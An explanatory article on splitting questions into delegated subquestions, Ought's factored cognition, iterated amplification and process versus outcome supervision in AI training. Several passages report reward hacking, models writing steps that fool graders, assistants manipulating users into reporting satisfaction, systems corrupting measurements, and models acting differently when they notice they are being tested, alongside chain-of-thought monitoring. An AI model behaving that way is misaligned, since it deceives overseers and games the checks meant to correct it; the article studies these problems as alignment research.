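# Decomposing complex reasoning into delegated subtasks for trustworthy machine learning

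## Splitting a question and delegating its parts

Some questions are too large for one person or one machine-learning system to answer well in one sitting, and the person asking often cannot check the answer. One approach is to split such a question into smaller ones, give each to a separate person or model, and combine the results into an answer to the original question. AI safety researchers took up this idea around 2016, at first as a thought experiment, and have since tried it with human participants and with language models. A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large amount of text, which enables it to answer questions in ordinary words.

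Managers often split work and delegate the parts. These researchers are interested in a version with the unusual rule that whoever answers a part may know nothing about the whole question.

### Closed and open-ended questions

In a 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the non-profit research group Ought distinguished closed tasks from open-ended ones. Closed tasks have a clear measure of success, such as territory in a game of Go or a company's revenue. In an open-ended task, working out what it would mean to do well is a large part of the job. Getting Bob to buy a book is closed, because it's clear whether he has paid, but finding a book that will help him is open-ended, because somebody first has to work out what he needs help with and which kinds of help he would want. "Should I have laser eye surgery?" and "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" are also open-ended.

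A question can be difficult without being open-ended. A proof can take years to find, but a computer can check it line by line once it exists. The person asking a question may also be unable to judge the answer even when the question is not open-ended. For example, a passage in a book may settle a question completely, but someone who has not read the book cannot tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one.

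The problem becomes practical when the asker has to reward an answer. Suppose the experts want only a high score, whatever the asker gives it for. The score might be money for a human expert, while for a machine-learning system it is a reward signal, a number that rates the system's output and that training pushes the system to raise. The asker can base the score on the result of a closed task, but the result of an open-ended one may take ten years to appear and may be hard to interpret even then. The asker cannot check the experts' reasoning either, having gone to them because they know more. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, gave the example of a funder who wants the best way to treat cancer and pays researchers who also want citations.

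### From the root question to one that anyone can check

Ought's standard example starts with a person who wears glasses and is considering laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another is in favour because, over ten years, the operation will make up for the money and time spent on it. To someone who knows little about the procedure, the two answers look equally good. Whether to have the surgery is the root question, meaning the hard, top-level question that someone wants answered.

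A simpler question is which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the subject discuss. If one answer lists appearance, cost and the risk of complications, and another lists fraud and cancer, someone without a medical degree can choose between them by reading the ten posts.

Ought closed the gap with questions of middling difficulty, which gives a tree like this:

- Should I have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses?
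  - Which factors should I consider?
    - Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?
    - Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention?
  - How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?
  - Given those comparisons, what should I decide?

Every line under the root is a subquestion, a smaller question whose answer helps to answer a larger one. Decomposition means both the act of splitting a question and the tree that results. Recomposition is the step that combines the answers to subquestions into an answer to the larger question. Here, somebody merges the factors from the posts and the trial into one list, which informs the comparison of surgery with glasses, which in turn informs the decision. Nobody can start the comparison before the list exists, so people cannot always work on the parts of a decomposition at the same time. No clinical trial records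 how much the asker minds wearing glasses or fears a rare complication, so whoever answers the last subquestion needs that information from the asker.

Checking an answer at the bottom of the tree does not show whether it rests on the right sources. Reading the ten posts can confirm what they discuss, but not whether people on Reddit talk about the factors that matter. A complication that appears after fifteen years might be missing from both the posts and the latest trial. The choice of those two sources therefore needs its own check, perhaps through a further subquestion about long-term results.

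Ought built the example to show how an asker can judge answers that experts have already given, which it called factored evaluation. The asker has two candidate answers to the root question and asks easier subquestions to find the better one. An asker can also use the same tree to produce an answer without starting from any candidates.

Stuhlmüller gave an example in which the judge starts with no knowledge of the subject and has not read the Wikipedia article about it. The judge must decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the material. The strength of that argument depends on whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full size. Two experts offer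 rival quotations from the article on this point, and in one of them the makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The judge can pick the right quotation without understanding anything else about the project.

### A person who consults copies of that person

The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In January 2016, Christiano described a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano wanted to define precisely what a person's more enlightened judgement would be. Christiano thought this was the best definition available, but admitted that it had many problems.

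In October 2016, Christiano's *capability amplification* worked through a small example in which an assistant cannot say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The asker instead asks how to quantify solubility, and the assistant replies that it is measured by how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Two more questions establish that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The asker divides one figure by the other and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. No single reply contained that answer, and the first was useful only for showing the asker what to look up next. Christiano called making an answerer stronger in this way amplification, and intended to use it in training AI systems.

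Stuhlmüller, formerly a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to work on the same problem. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018, according to its *Ought — General Support (2018)*, and Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisors, made a separate grant. Ought called its subject factored cognition, which means solving hard problems by combining many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking from contributors "who don't know the big picture", as Ought's *Factored Cognition* puts it.

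Ought explained the appeal of delegation with a thought experiment. It compares what you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer with what you could answer if, during that time, you could also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and willing as you are and also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, there are 10,100 helpers, who together put in about 2,500 hours of thinking, with none working for more than 15 minutes.

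### The workspace

To try this with real people, Ought needed each person to see only a small part of the problem. The design it presented in May 2018 gives every question its own workspace, where one person works for a short time, such as 15 minutes. That person can reply to the question, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for someone else, who has the same options, so the questions and answers form a tree.

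The person in each workspace sees only one subquestion, whatever the asker passed along with it, and later the answers to any further subquestions. Because each workspace goes to a new person and time is short, nobody can build up an unwritten understanding of the problem. In Ought's more formal description, the human is a fixed rule that maps the contents of a workspace to an action, with no memory from one workspace to the next. When the action is to ask a subquestion, the parent workspace gains a reference to it, and a new workspace opens with that subquestion at the top.

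When a subquestion is answered in isolation, whoever writes it has to include the context needed to answer it. Someone who has seen the tree above can understand "How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?", but a stranger doesn't know which factors or what kind of surgery, so the subquestion has to specify both. Language models also leave out context. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without more context, and then asked them again instead of reliably fixing them.

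If everyone can ask further questions, the tree of questions could grow forever, so each workspace has a budget. The person working in it divides the budget among the subquestions and can give more to one that looks hard.

A pointer is a short reference to a large object, which the recipient can open or simply pass on. With pointers, someone can ask why a novel's protagonist crashed the car without pasting in the whole novel, or return a long essay as a one-line reply. A person can also carry out one step of a long procedure without knowing what the procedure is for. To add up a list of numbers, someone takes the first number, sends a pointer to the rest of the list with a request for its sum, and adds the two when the reply arrives. In principle, any computer program can run this way. It is much less clear whether people who work in such short spells can come up with the right program for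 a hard problem.

The person in a workspace does not have to see right away how to split a problem. They can ask what approach to take as one subquestion and, once they have a reply, ask for the result of applying that approach as another.

Software that runs language models now has many of the same parts, though often because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long job soon fills it. The model in charge therefore hands pieces of the job to other model sessions, called subagents, and reads only what they report. In *Hermes* (2026), a subagent receives only its own task, not the original problem. The subagents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) work only from the instructions, notes and files they receive. The notes may list false statements with their counterexamples, so that no subagent tries to prove them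 again.

Newer systems also limit the tree. A worker in *Partial Routing* (2026) starts with a fresh context and a written brief, and can make only a limited number of model calls before it must report. It is less isolated than a worker in Ought's design because it shares a workspace with the model that sent it. To guard against endless delegation, *LCM* (2026) requires a sub-agent to state which part of its work it is handing over and which part it is keeping. If it would keep nothing, the system rejects the request and the sub-agent must do the work itself.

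### Division of labour, step-by-step reasoning and second opinions

In factored cognition, contributors who each work only briefly decide how to divide the task and also do the rest of the work. Car makers also divide their work, with one group designing the engine and another the steering, and the person who makes a single part may know little about how it fits into the car. But in most joint work everybody knows what the common task is and stays with their part long enough to become good at it. Wikipedia's editors, for example, can spend years on one topic. Crowdsourcing sites are more like factored cognition, since strangers there do small jobs with little context, but somebody has usually fixed the division in advance. In *capability amplification*, Christiano granted that organising work in factored cognition is in some sense the general problem of organising human collaboration. He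 was most interested in how a group can work with a concept slightly too complicated for any one member to understand, a difficulty that the usual ways of collaborating mostly do not address.

A language model that reasons step by step also breaks a problem into pieces. In this method, called chain of thought, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer and may even pose subquestions. But all the steps share one context, so the model has access to the entire problem at every step. If the question hints at which answer the asker would like, the hint can influence late steps as easily as early ones. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of using subquestions. In the first, the model answers all the subquestions in the same context. In the second, it answers each in a separate context, so only the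 second is factored cognition.

Asking several people the same question differs from splitting it, because each person has to answer the whole root question. For example, a patient might consult five eye surgeons and follow the majority. Independent opinions can cancel out individual mistakes, but if the question is too big for any of the five surgeons, a vote won't make it smaller. The two methods are easy to combine. Someone in a workspace could send the same subquestion to three people and compare their replies before using any of them.

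## Why delegated reasoning is considered central to trustworthy machine learning

Splitting a question among dozens of people who each see only a fragment of it is slow, but researchers at Ought and elsewhere thought it worthwhile because of how people train machine-learning systems. Training improves whatever the trainer can score. For many important questions, nobody can score the result in time, and the asker knows too little to judge the answer by reading it. The trainer can still examine how the system reached its answer if the steps are small enough to follow. An answer deserves more trust if somebody has endorsed every step than if it only sounds right.

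Every link in this argument is open to objection. The case for supervising the process looked stronger in 2023 than it does now.

### Training improves whatever can be scored

In 2019 Ought observed that trainers knew how to apply machine learning only where they had a clean metric or quick feedback. In its example, a program can measure how long someone stays on Facebook's news feed but not whether the time was well spent, so the feed becomes good at keeping people scrolling. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in ways its designers did not want. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

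Trainers can improve a system's score by closing each loophole it finds and training again, but Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argued in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that this works only for loopholes somebody notices. Decisions that look harmless individually can have large effects together, and a trainer who fixes the visible problems may leave their cause in place.

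In a more recent interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

Grading each reasoning step instead of the final result does not by itself eliminate reward hacking, because a model can also exploit the step grades.

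### Outcomes that come late or not at all

Training a model takes so many graded answers that outcomes that are slow to appear are nearly useless for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason about mathematics and code. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million answers. A program could grade them immediately because it had the correct results or a set of tests. Grading five million recommendations about eye surgery would not be feasible if it meant waiting ten years to see how the patients fared.

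Some outcomes stay ambiguous no matter how long one waits. A patient who is happy after eye surgery might have been just as happy with glasses, and nobody can observe both outcomes. For rare disasters, there may be no outcome to learn from.

Trainers can partly work around this by using questions about the past, such as which of two treatments did better in a completed trial. They hide the result from the system and grade its answers against the record. This gives quick feedback on questions that take a long time to resolve, and it should help wherever the future resembles the past and the record is clear. It works less well for advice. Hospitals record complication rates, but no archive contains the right trade-off between a small risk of complications and a particular person's dislike of glasses. If trainers instead grade against something that is recorded, such as whether patients said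 they were satisfied a month later, the score again diverges from the goal.

### An asker who knows less than the answerer

People often consult experts they cannot match, and they can check what they are told by questioning the expert or looking things up. It is not obvious why this should fail with a machine. In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked a question over with a language model did better than either people or the model did alone.

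Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Bowman's data in *Confirmation bias*. Participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when they went beyond a single exchange with the model, which suggests that careful cross-examination was not what helped. A simpler strategy would explain much of the gain: participants could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

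The main experiment gave people better tools for checking answers. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. These subjects were chosen so that few participants would already know the answers. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, which was right 75% of the time. They knew it was mostly but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

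After their research, the participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. They got 73 to 74% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. The second group of recruits received a $15 bonus for each correct answer but was still overconfident. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any one of its claims.

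Ten other people answered the same questions with a search engine and no model. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, though the result fits the idea that reading a confident answer first makes it harder to find the mistake.

The experiment supports the claim that an asker often cannot judge a whole answer, even with time and a search engine, but it gives less support to the proposed remedy. Half of the 106 participants also received a list of subquestions from GPT-4 to guide their research, such as what a particular Lojban word means, and they did no better than the rest. Recchia and colleagues also tried an automated version, in which a model split each answer into separate facts, a program checked the facts by web search, and the model combined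 the results into a verdict. This did not outperform asking the model directly.

Neither attempt fully tested factored cognition. Experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's subquestions likely to help. The person who researched the subquestions had already read the root question and the model's answer, so the answer could have influenced the research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues wrote in *Confirmation Bias*, which appeared at a conference in March 2026, that their null results apply to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about the wider prospects of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system.

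In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people chatted with an older model that answered three in four questions correctly. The participants answered 71% correctly, slightly worse than the model alone. Some participants also saw the model's best arguments for both answers. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, where a judge is most needed.

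### The case for supervising the process

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, also of Ought, turned these points into an argument about how to train machine learning systems. They distinguished outcome supervision, which trains or checks a system only on its final result, from process supervision, which trains or checks it on the steps it takes to reach that result. People already rely on process when they cannot wait for outcomes. For example, engineers trust a new bridge before any lorry has crossed it because they have checked the design and the calculations.

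Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for preferring to train systems on process rather than results. One is that systems trained on results will get better at persuading people and chasing quick goals before they get better at helping people think, because feedback on results is easy to get for short tasks but hard or impossible to get for long ones such as policy or research. If people can break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, trainers can give feedback on those.

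The other reason was safety. If a very capable system is rewarded based on measurements of how well things are going, and corrupting the measurements is easier than making things go well, training pushes the system towards corrupting them. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that aims to satisfy users and might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead grade each action on its merits when it happens, training does not reward the assistant for changing what they will want later, though it could still do so by accident.

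Process supervision needs parts whose jobs make sense to a person, so dividing a system into parts is not enough. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, contains a component that looks like a model of the game world. But its designers trained all the components together to win, so that component only has to help predict good moves, and nobody can check it separately against the rules of chess.

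Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that, for any single measure of success, training the whole system on that measure can almost always do better than keeping its parts understandable. In image recognition and language, systems trained that way had already replaced more structured ones. Process supervision also demands more of the supervisor. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that a trainer can score a computer chip's layout by its size and power consumption, but supervising each design decision takes detailed knowledge of chip design. They proposed improving the supervisor's understanding and named amplification as one way to do it.

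### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind were the first to thoroughly compare the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language, primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version of their model learned from solutions worked out by humans, and another learned only from whether its final answer was right. In half of the comparisons, a second model trained to score solutions, called a reward model, helped choose among 96 attempts. Human raters then counted how often solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

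| How the model learned | Wrong final answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model helps choose | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human worked solutions, reward model helps choose | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The final answers were about equally good, but the quality of the reasoning differed. In one case the model correctly concluded that a man needs 12 face masks every two days, but its reasoning relied on the false statement that there are two days in a day. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be about 8% if a step counted as faulty only when both raters said so, and 32% if one rater was enough.

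Feedback on final answers can also teach a model to judge individual steps, which makes the two methods less distinct. The reward model in the table was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its step-by-step predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Training a model to score well on this reward model, instead of rewarding right answers directly, cut faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warned that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. In other fields bad behaviour can be rewarded, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

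The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) took up the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. One reward model learned from these labels and another from final answers, and each then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. The step-trained model picked a solution with the right answer for 78% of the test problems, more than the answer-trained model or a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step-trained model scored 73%, the answer-trained model 64% and the majority vote 61%.

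The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison unfair. To correct this, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, labelled by their best step-trained model instead of by people. Supervising steps again gave better results, whatever the amount of data. Their explanation is that a label on a step shows where the error is, unlike a label on the whole solution. They thought Uesato's team had found no difference in final answers because it had so few step labels.

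Researchers often expect safety measures to reduce a model's performance, a loss they call an alignment tax. In the high point for process supervision, Lightman and colleagues found that this seemingly safer method also scored better, even when only final answers counted. They said they did not know how far the result would hold outside mathematics.

Lightman's labellers could see the correct final answer while they judged the steps, and Uesato's could see a complete reference solution. The argument for process supervision is about questions for which nobody has either. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train a model to maximize its scores, so nothing in the experiment pushed a model to write flawed steps that would score well.

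### Reasoning models trained on final answers

DeepSeek did the reverse in January 2025, when it trained a model called R1-Zero without grading its reasoning. Guo and colleagues report that the model earned reward only for a correct result and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, its success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over repeated attempts raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. R1-Zero also began to write longer reasoning, check its work and go back to earlier steps, though nobody had shown it how. Guo and colleagues suspected that examples of human reasoning would have held it back.

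DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early on and abandoned them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the main danger is that a model can learn to write steps that look correct to the grader but are not. Guo and colleagues avoided all learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking in long training runs. They used fixed rules instead, which are harder to exploit.

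By 2026 this reasoning had become standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek did not need a grader for individual reasoning steps because a program can check answers in mathematics and code.

R1-Zero achieved these results with less readable reasoning, mixing English and Chinese within a single chain. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly, so the best-scoring reasoning was not quite the easiest for a person to follow.

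These models show that good reasoning doesn't require someone to supervise the steps. Where a rule can check the result, outcome supervision takes less work and has performed extremely well. The models are much weaker evidence about questions like the one about eye surgery. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing and that a model can learn to exploit a grader that is itself a model. In the last stage of training the finished R1 model, they used rewards based on human preferences only during the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

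DeepSeek's tests give limited support to the idea that a model that learns to reason on checkable problems will carry the skill over to other problems. A stage of training devoted to reasoning raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 50 to 56. The final stage, which included preference-based rewards, raised it from 62 to 88. AlpacaEval measures which answers a grader prefers, so neither gain is good evidence that the model's advice became sounder.

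Even in mathematics, a program can't grade every task by its final answer, because a proof has no final number to compare with the correct one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They had mathematicians grade proofs, trained a verifier to imitate the grades, and then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would accept. With many attempts and rounds of checking, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

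The company that had dropped step-level graders therefore returned to judging reasoning when checking the final result was no longer enough to establish correctness. But its verifier reads a whole proof at once, so this example supports supervising the reasoning process more than it supports dividing it into small pieces.

### Are small steps easier to check?

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces DeepSeek's project, the team also gave up step-level graders because it was hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. An equation on its own line is an obvious step, but it is much harder to tell where one step ends in a paragraph that weighs the risk of dry eyes against the nuisance of contact lenses.

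Checking took effort even in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of trial questions. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

Researchers have since found ways to label steps with much less human work. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes one in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step counts as good if the completions often reach the right answer. This is outcome supervision applied at more points in the solution, so it works only for questions whose answers are already known.

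Ought's solution, factored evaluation, was to keep dividing any step that is too hard to judge. A trainer can then use the verdicts as a training signal. The approach assumes that judging gets easier as the steps get smaller, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* provides some evidence that it can. At first, the paper's verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low grade, even if the flaws it reported did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether each reported flaw was real, which they found easier than looking for flaws from scratch. The added check raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. In the last two rounds of training, these checks replaced the human graders.

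Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a gap in a proof, but people who argue about surgery or public policy have no such standard. A separate problem is whether every hard question can be divided into parts that someone can judge.

### Sound steps and a sound whole

A deductive proof guarantees a true conclusion if its premises are true and every step is valid. Most reasoning about what to do has no such guarantee. For example, every sentence in a report on laser eye surgery could be accurate even though its writer consulted only clinics that sell the operation. A checker who sees one sentence at a time would approve them all and miss the one-sided sourcing.

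Lightman and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. In the first phase of their project, labellers approved or rejected possible next steps, and the solution continued from a step they had approved. It often got stuck in endless runs of reasonable statements that made hardly any progress. Uesato and colleagues warned that harmless-looking decisions can add up to a large effect. They raised this against outcome supervision, but it applies here as well. Someone trying to deceive can go further and split a false argument so that nobody can find the faulty step.

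These cases show that endorsed steps don't guarantee a correct answer, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that an answer with endorsed steps deserves more trust than one without. Uesato and colleagues found some evidence for this claim when they let their models decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining questions fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for a model trained on human worked solutions, but only threefold for the model trained on final answers alone. They tentatively suggest that when the steps are usually sound, a bad step is a useful warning that the answer is wrong.

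These cases weaken the safety argument less than the argument about accuracy. A system that is rewarded for each step has less incentive to pursue a distant result by means nobody would approve, even if its answers are no more accurate. But this holds only if the people or models grading the steps are not rewarding whatever seems to lead to a good result. Uesato and colleagues noted that a person who appears to be judging a step may really be judging where it will lead.

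Accuracy still requires someone to check what the steps leave out. In a tree of subquestions, that person has to judge whether the subquestions cover the root question, which requires seeing more of the tree than the people working on its parts do.

### Routes to trust that need no decomposition

When a program can check an answer, as it can with a formal proof, people can trust the answer without splitting the question into subtasks. Two other approaches also don't involve splitting it. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal computations, for example to find out whether it represents a statement as false while asserting it. Other researchers have a person or a second model look for signs of cheating in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

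Monitoring depends on faithful reasoning, meaning written steps that reflect what actually produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written steps may not be faithful, because most of the computation happens in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They thought this caution mattered most where a model might deceive. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, in which separate parts carry out separate steps. Answering each subquestion in an isolated context is one way to build such a system. Interpretability avoids the problem by not relying on the written steps.

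Both approaches are better at catching dishonesty than mistakes. A model can honestly recommend surgery and still be wrong about the risks, and neither its activations nor its tone will reveal the error. A monitor can also look for errors in the written reasoning, but if that reasoning is too long or technical to follow, the monitor, like the asker, can't check it directly and may have to split it into parts.

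## Training models on answers built from subquestions

A deep tree of subquestions needs too many answerers to be practical. If every question leads to two more, each extra level doubles the number of answerers at the bottom, and a tree thirty levels deep needs more than a billion of them. A shallow tree is practical, and its answers can serve as training data. Researchers run the tree on many questions and train a model to give the same answers directly, without subquestions, a step called distillation. The distilled model can then serve as the helper in another shallow tree, which should give better answers than the first because its helpers are better.

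Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a training method called iterated amplification on this cycle in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They intended it for questions whose outcomes take a long time to appear and whose answers people can't judge reliably, such as which of two transit system designs is better for a city.

### The training loop

In each cycle a person splits questions, the current model answers the parts, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the results:

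```
repeat for many cycles:
    for each question in a fresh sample:
        notes = empty
        repeat a fixed number of times:
            subquestion = person's next subquestion, given question and notes
            subanswer   = model's answer to subquestion
            add subquestion and subanswer to notes
        answer = person's answer to question, given notes
        save (question, answer)
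    train model to produce answer from question alone
```

The person asks one subquestion at a time, so a later one can depend on an earlier reply.

Suppose the person can add only two numbers at a time, and the model starts out knowing nothing. In the first cycle the person answers questions such as 4 + 7 without help, and the model learns to add pairs. In the second cycle the question is 4 + 7 + 1 + 6. The person asks the model for 4 + 7 and for 1 + 6, gets 11 and 7, and adds them to get 18. The model then trains on the whole question and its answer, along with many other sums of four numbers, until it can do them without splitting them up. In the third cycle it supplies 18 and 19 for the two halves of 4 + 7 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 9 + 3 + 5, and the person adds them to get 37. By the tenth cycle the model is learning to add 1,024 numbers. Without a model, people would need 1,023 additions for each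 of those sums, but each training example still takes only two answers from the model and one addition by the person.

Nobody gives the model a correct total from outside, so it learns what counts as a good answer only from how the person splits questions and combines replies. This hardly matters for sums, but someone comparing transit designs has to decide how to weigh a cheaper fare against a slower journey, or which risks are acceptable. Christiano and his co-authors hoped that a model would learn such value judgements while learning to make complicated decisions.

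The finished model does not keep the tree of subquestions, and it may reach its answers in a completely different way from the person who split the questions. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving an interesting problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than considering it whole. However, it weakens the case for trusting the answers. A person endorsed the last steps behind every training example, but nobody sees any steps when the distilled model answers a new question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that adds oversight during training. Each time the target of the imitation changes, the person also inspects the model, with the model's help.

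### Five puzzles with known answers

The 2018 experiments used puzzles whose correct answers a computer could work out, so the researchers could measure how well the method did without being given those answers. In one, the model had to determine where an item ends up after dozens of repetitions of the same shuffle. In others, it had to evaluate a variable defined through a long chain of other variables, find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, or identify which of several separate networks a point belonged to.

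The fifth puzzle was similar to the sum above. A function takes six binary digits and returns −1, 0 or 1, and the task is to find its total over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star can be either digit, giving 16 inputs. The question is split by replacing the first star with 0 and then with 1, finding the totals for these two narrower patterns, and adding them. Once no stars remain, the answer is a single value to look up.

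The researchers used a short hand-written program in place of a human to split each puzzle by a fixed rule. To query it less often, they trained a second model to imitate how the program split questions and combined replies, then used this second model to produce the main model's training examples. Across the five puzzles, they needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce its own training answers.

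A model can therefore learn nearly as well from combinations of its own earlier answers as from correct answers, at least when the rule for splitting questions is sound. But the researchers already knew an exact splitting rule for every puzzle, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as in its very early stages.

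### Imitating an answer or rewarding one

In these experiments, the model learned to imitate the combined answer. A trainer can instead reward it for answers that do well under factored evaluation. Ought planned to have one language model write two candidate answers and to use the judge's choice between them as the reward. It described this scheme as amplification with reinforcement learning as the distillation step. Language models were still too weak for the scheme in 2019, so Ought tested the judging with people.

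A model trained by imitation can at best match what the person and the helpers can put together in that cycle. A model trained with rewards can find answers that they could recognise but not construct, just as a reader can follow a proof they could not have invented. The drawback of rewards is reward hacking, in which the model learns to give persuasive wrong answers. Such answers enter imitation training only if the person and the helpers produce them, whereas reward training pushes the model to find them. Christiano and his co-authors nevertheless suspected that many important applications would need rewards.

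In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) developed a version called recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on the behaviour of an agent, which is a system that acts in steps towards a goal. A reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well on the reward model. In the recursive version, agents already trained this way help the user evaluate the next one.

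One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants help the user judge them by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the user can use ordinary feedback to train an assistant for it.

The method relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues conceded that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they thought judging would be easier again if the user also asked for an explanation. If the user asks whether to get laser eye surgery, for example, assistants can examine a list of reasons more readily than a bare "yes", which contains nothing to examine.

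The split also has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant evaluates the dialogue, training could change it in any way. Leike's team suggested that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation and another could point out what the split leaves out.

To suggest how far the method might reach, they drew an analogy with mathematical logic. Write φ(x) for the user's verdict that behaviour x is good. Ordinary reward modelling looks for an x that makes φ(x) true. With one assistant the problem becomes

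∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means finding a behaviour x that passes whatever the assistant raises about it, y. Each further level of assistants adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all", and a finite number of alternations is enough to express basically every formal statement that mathematicians care about. The analogy is generous, because it presupposes that each assistant finds the y that matters and that the user then judges x correctly. Training guarantees neither.

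### A tree of book summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarize whole novels rather than solve puzzles. The models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time. A person needed more than 12 hours to read each book and another hour to write a summary.

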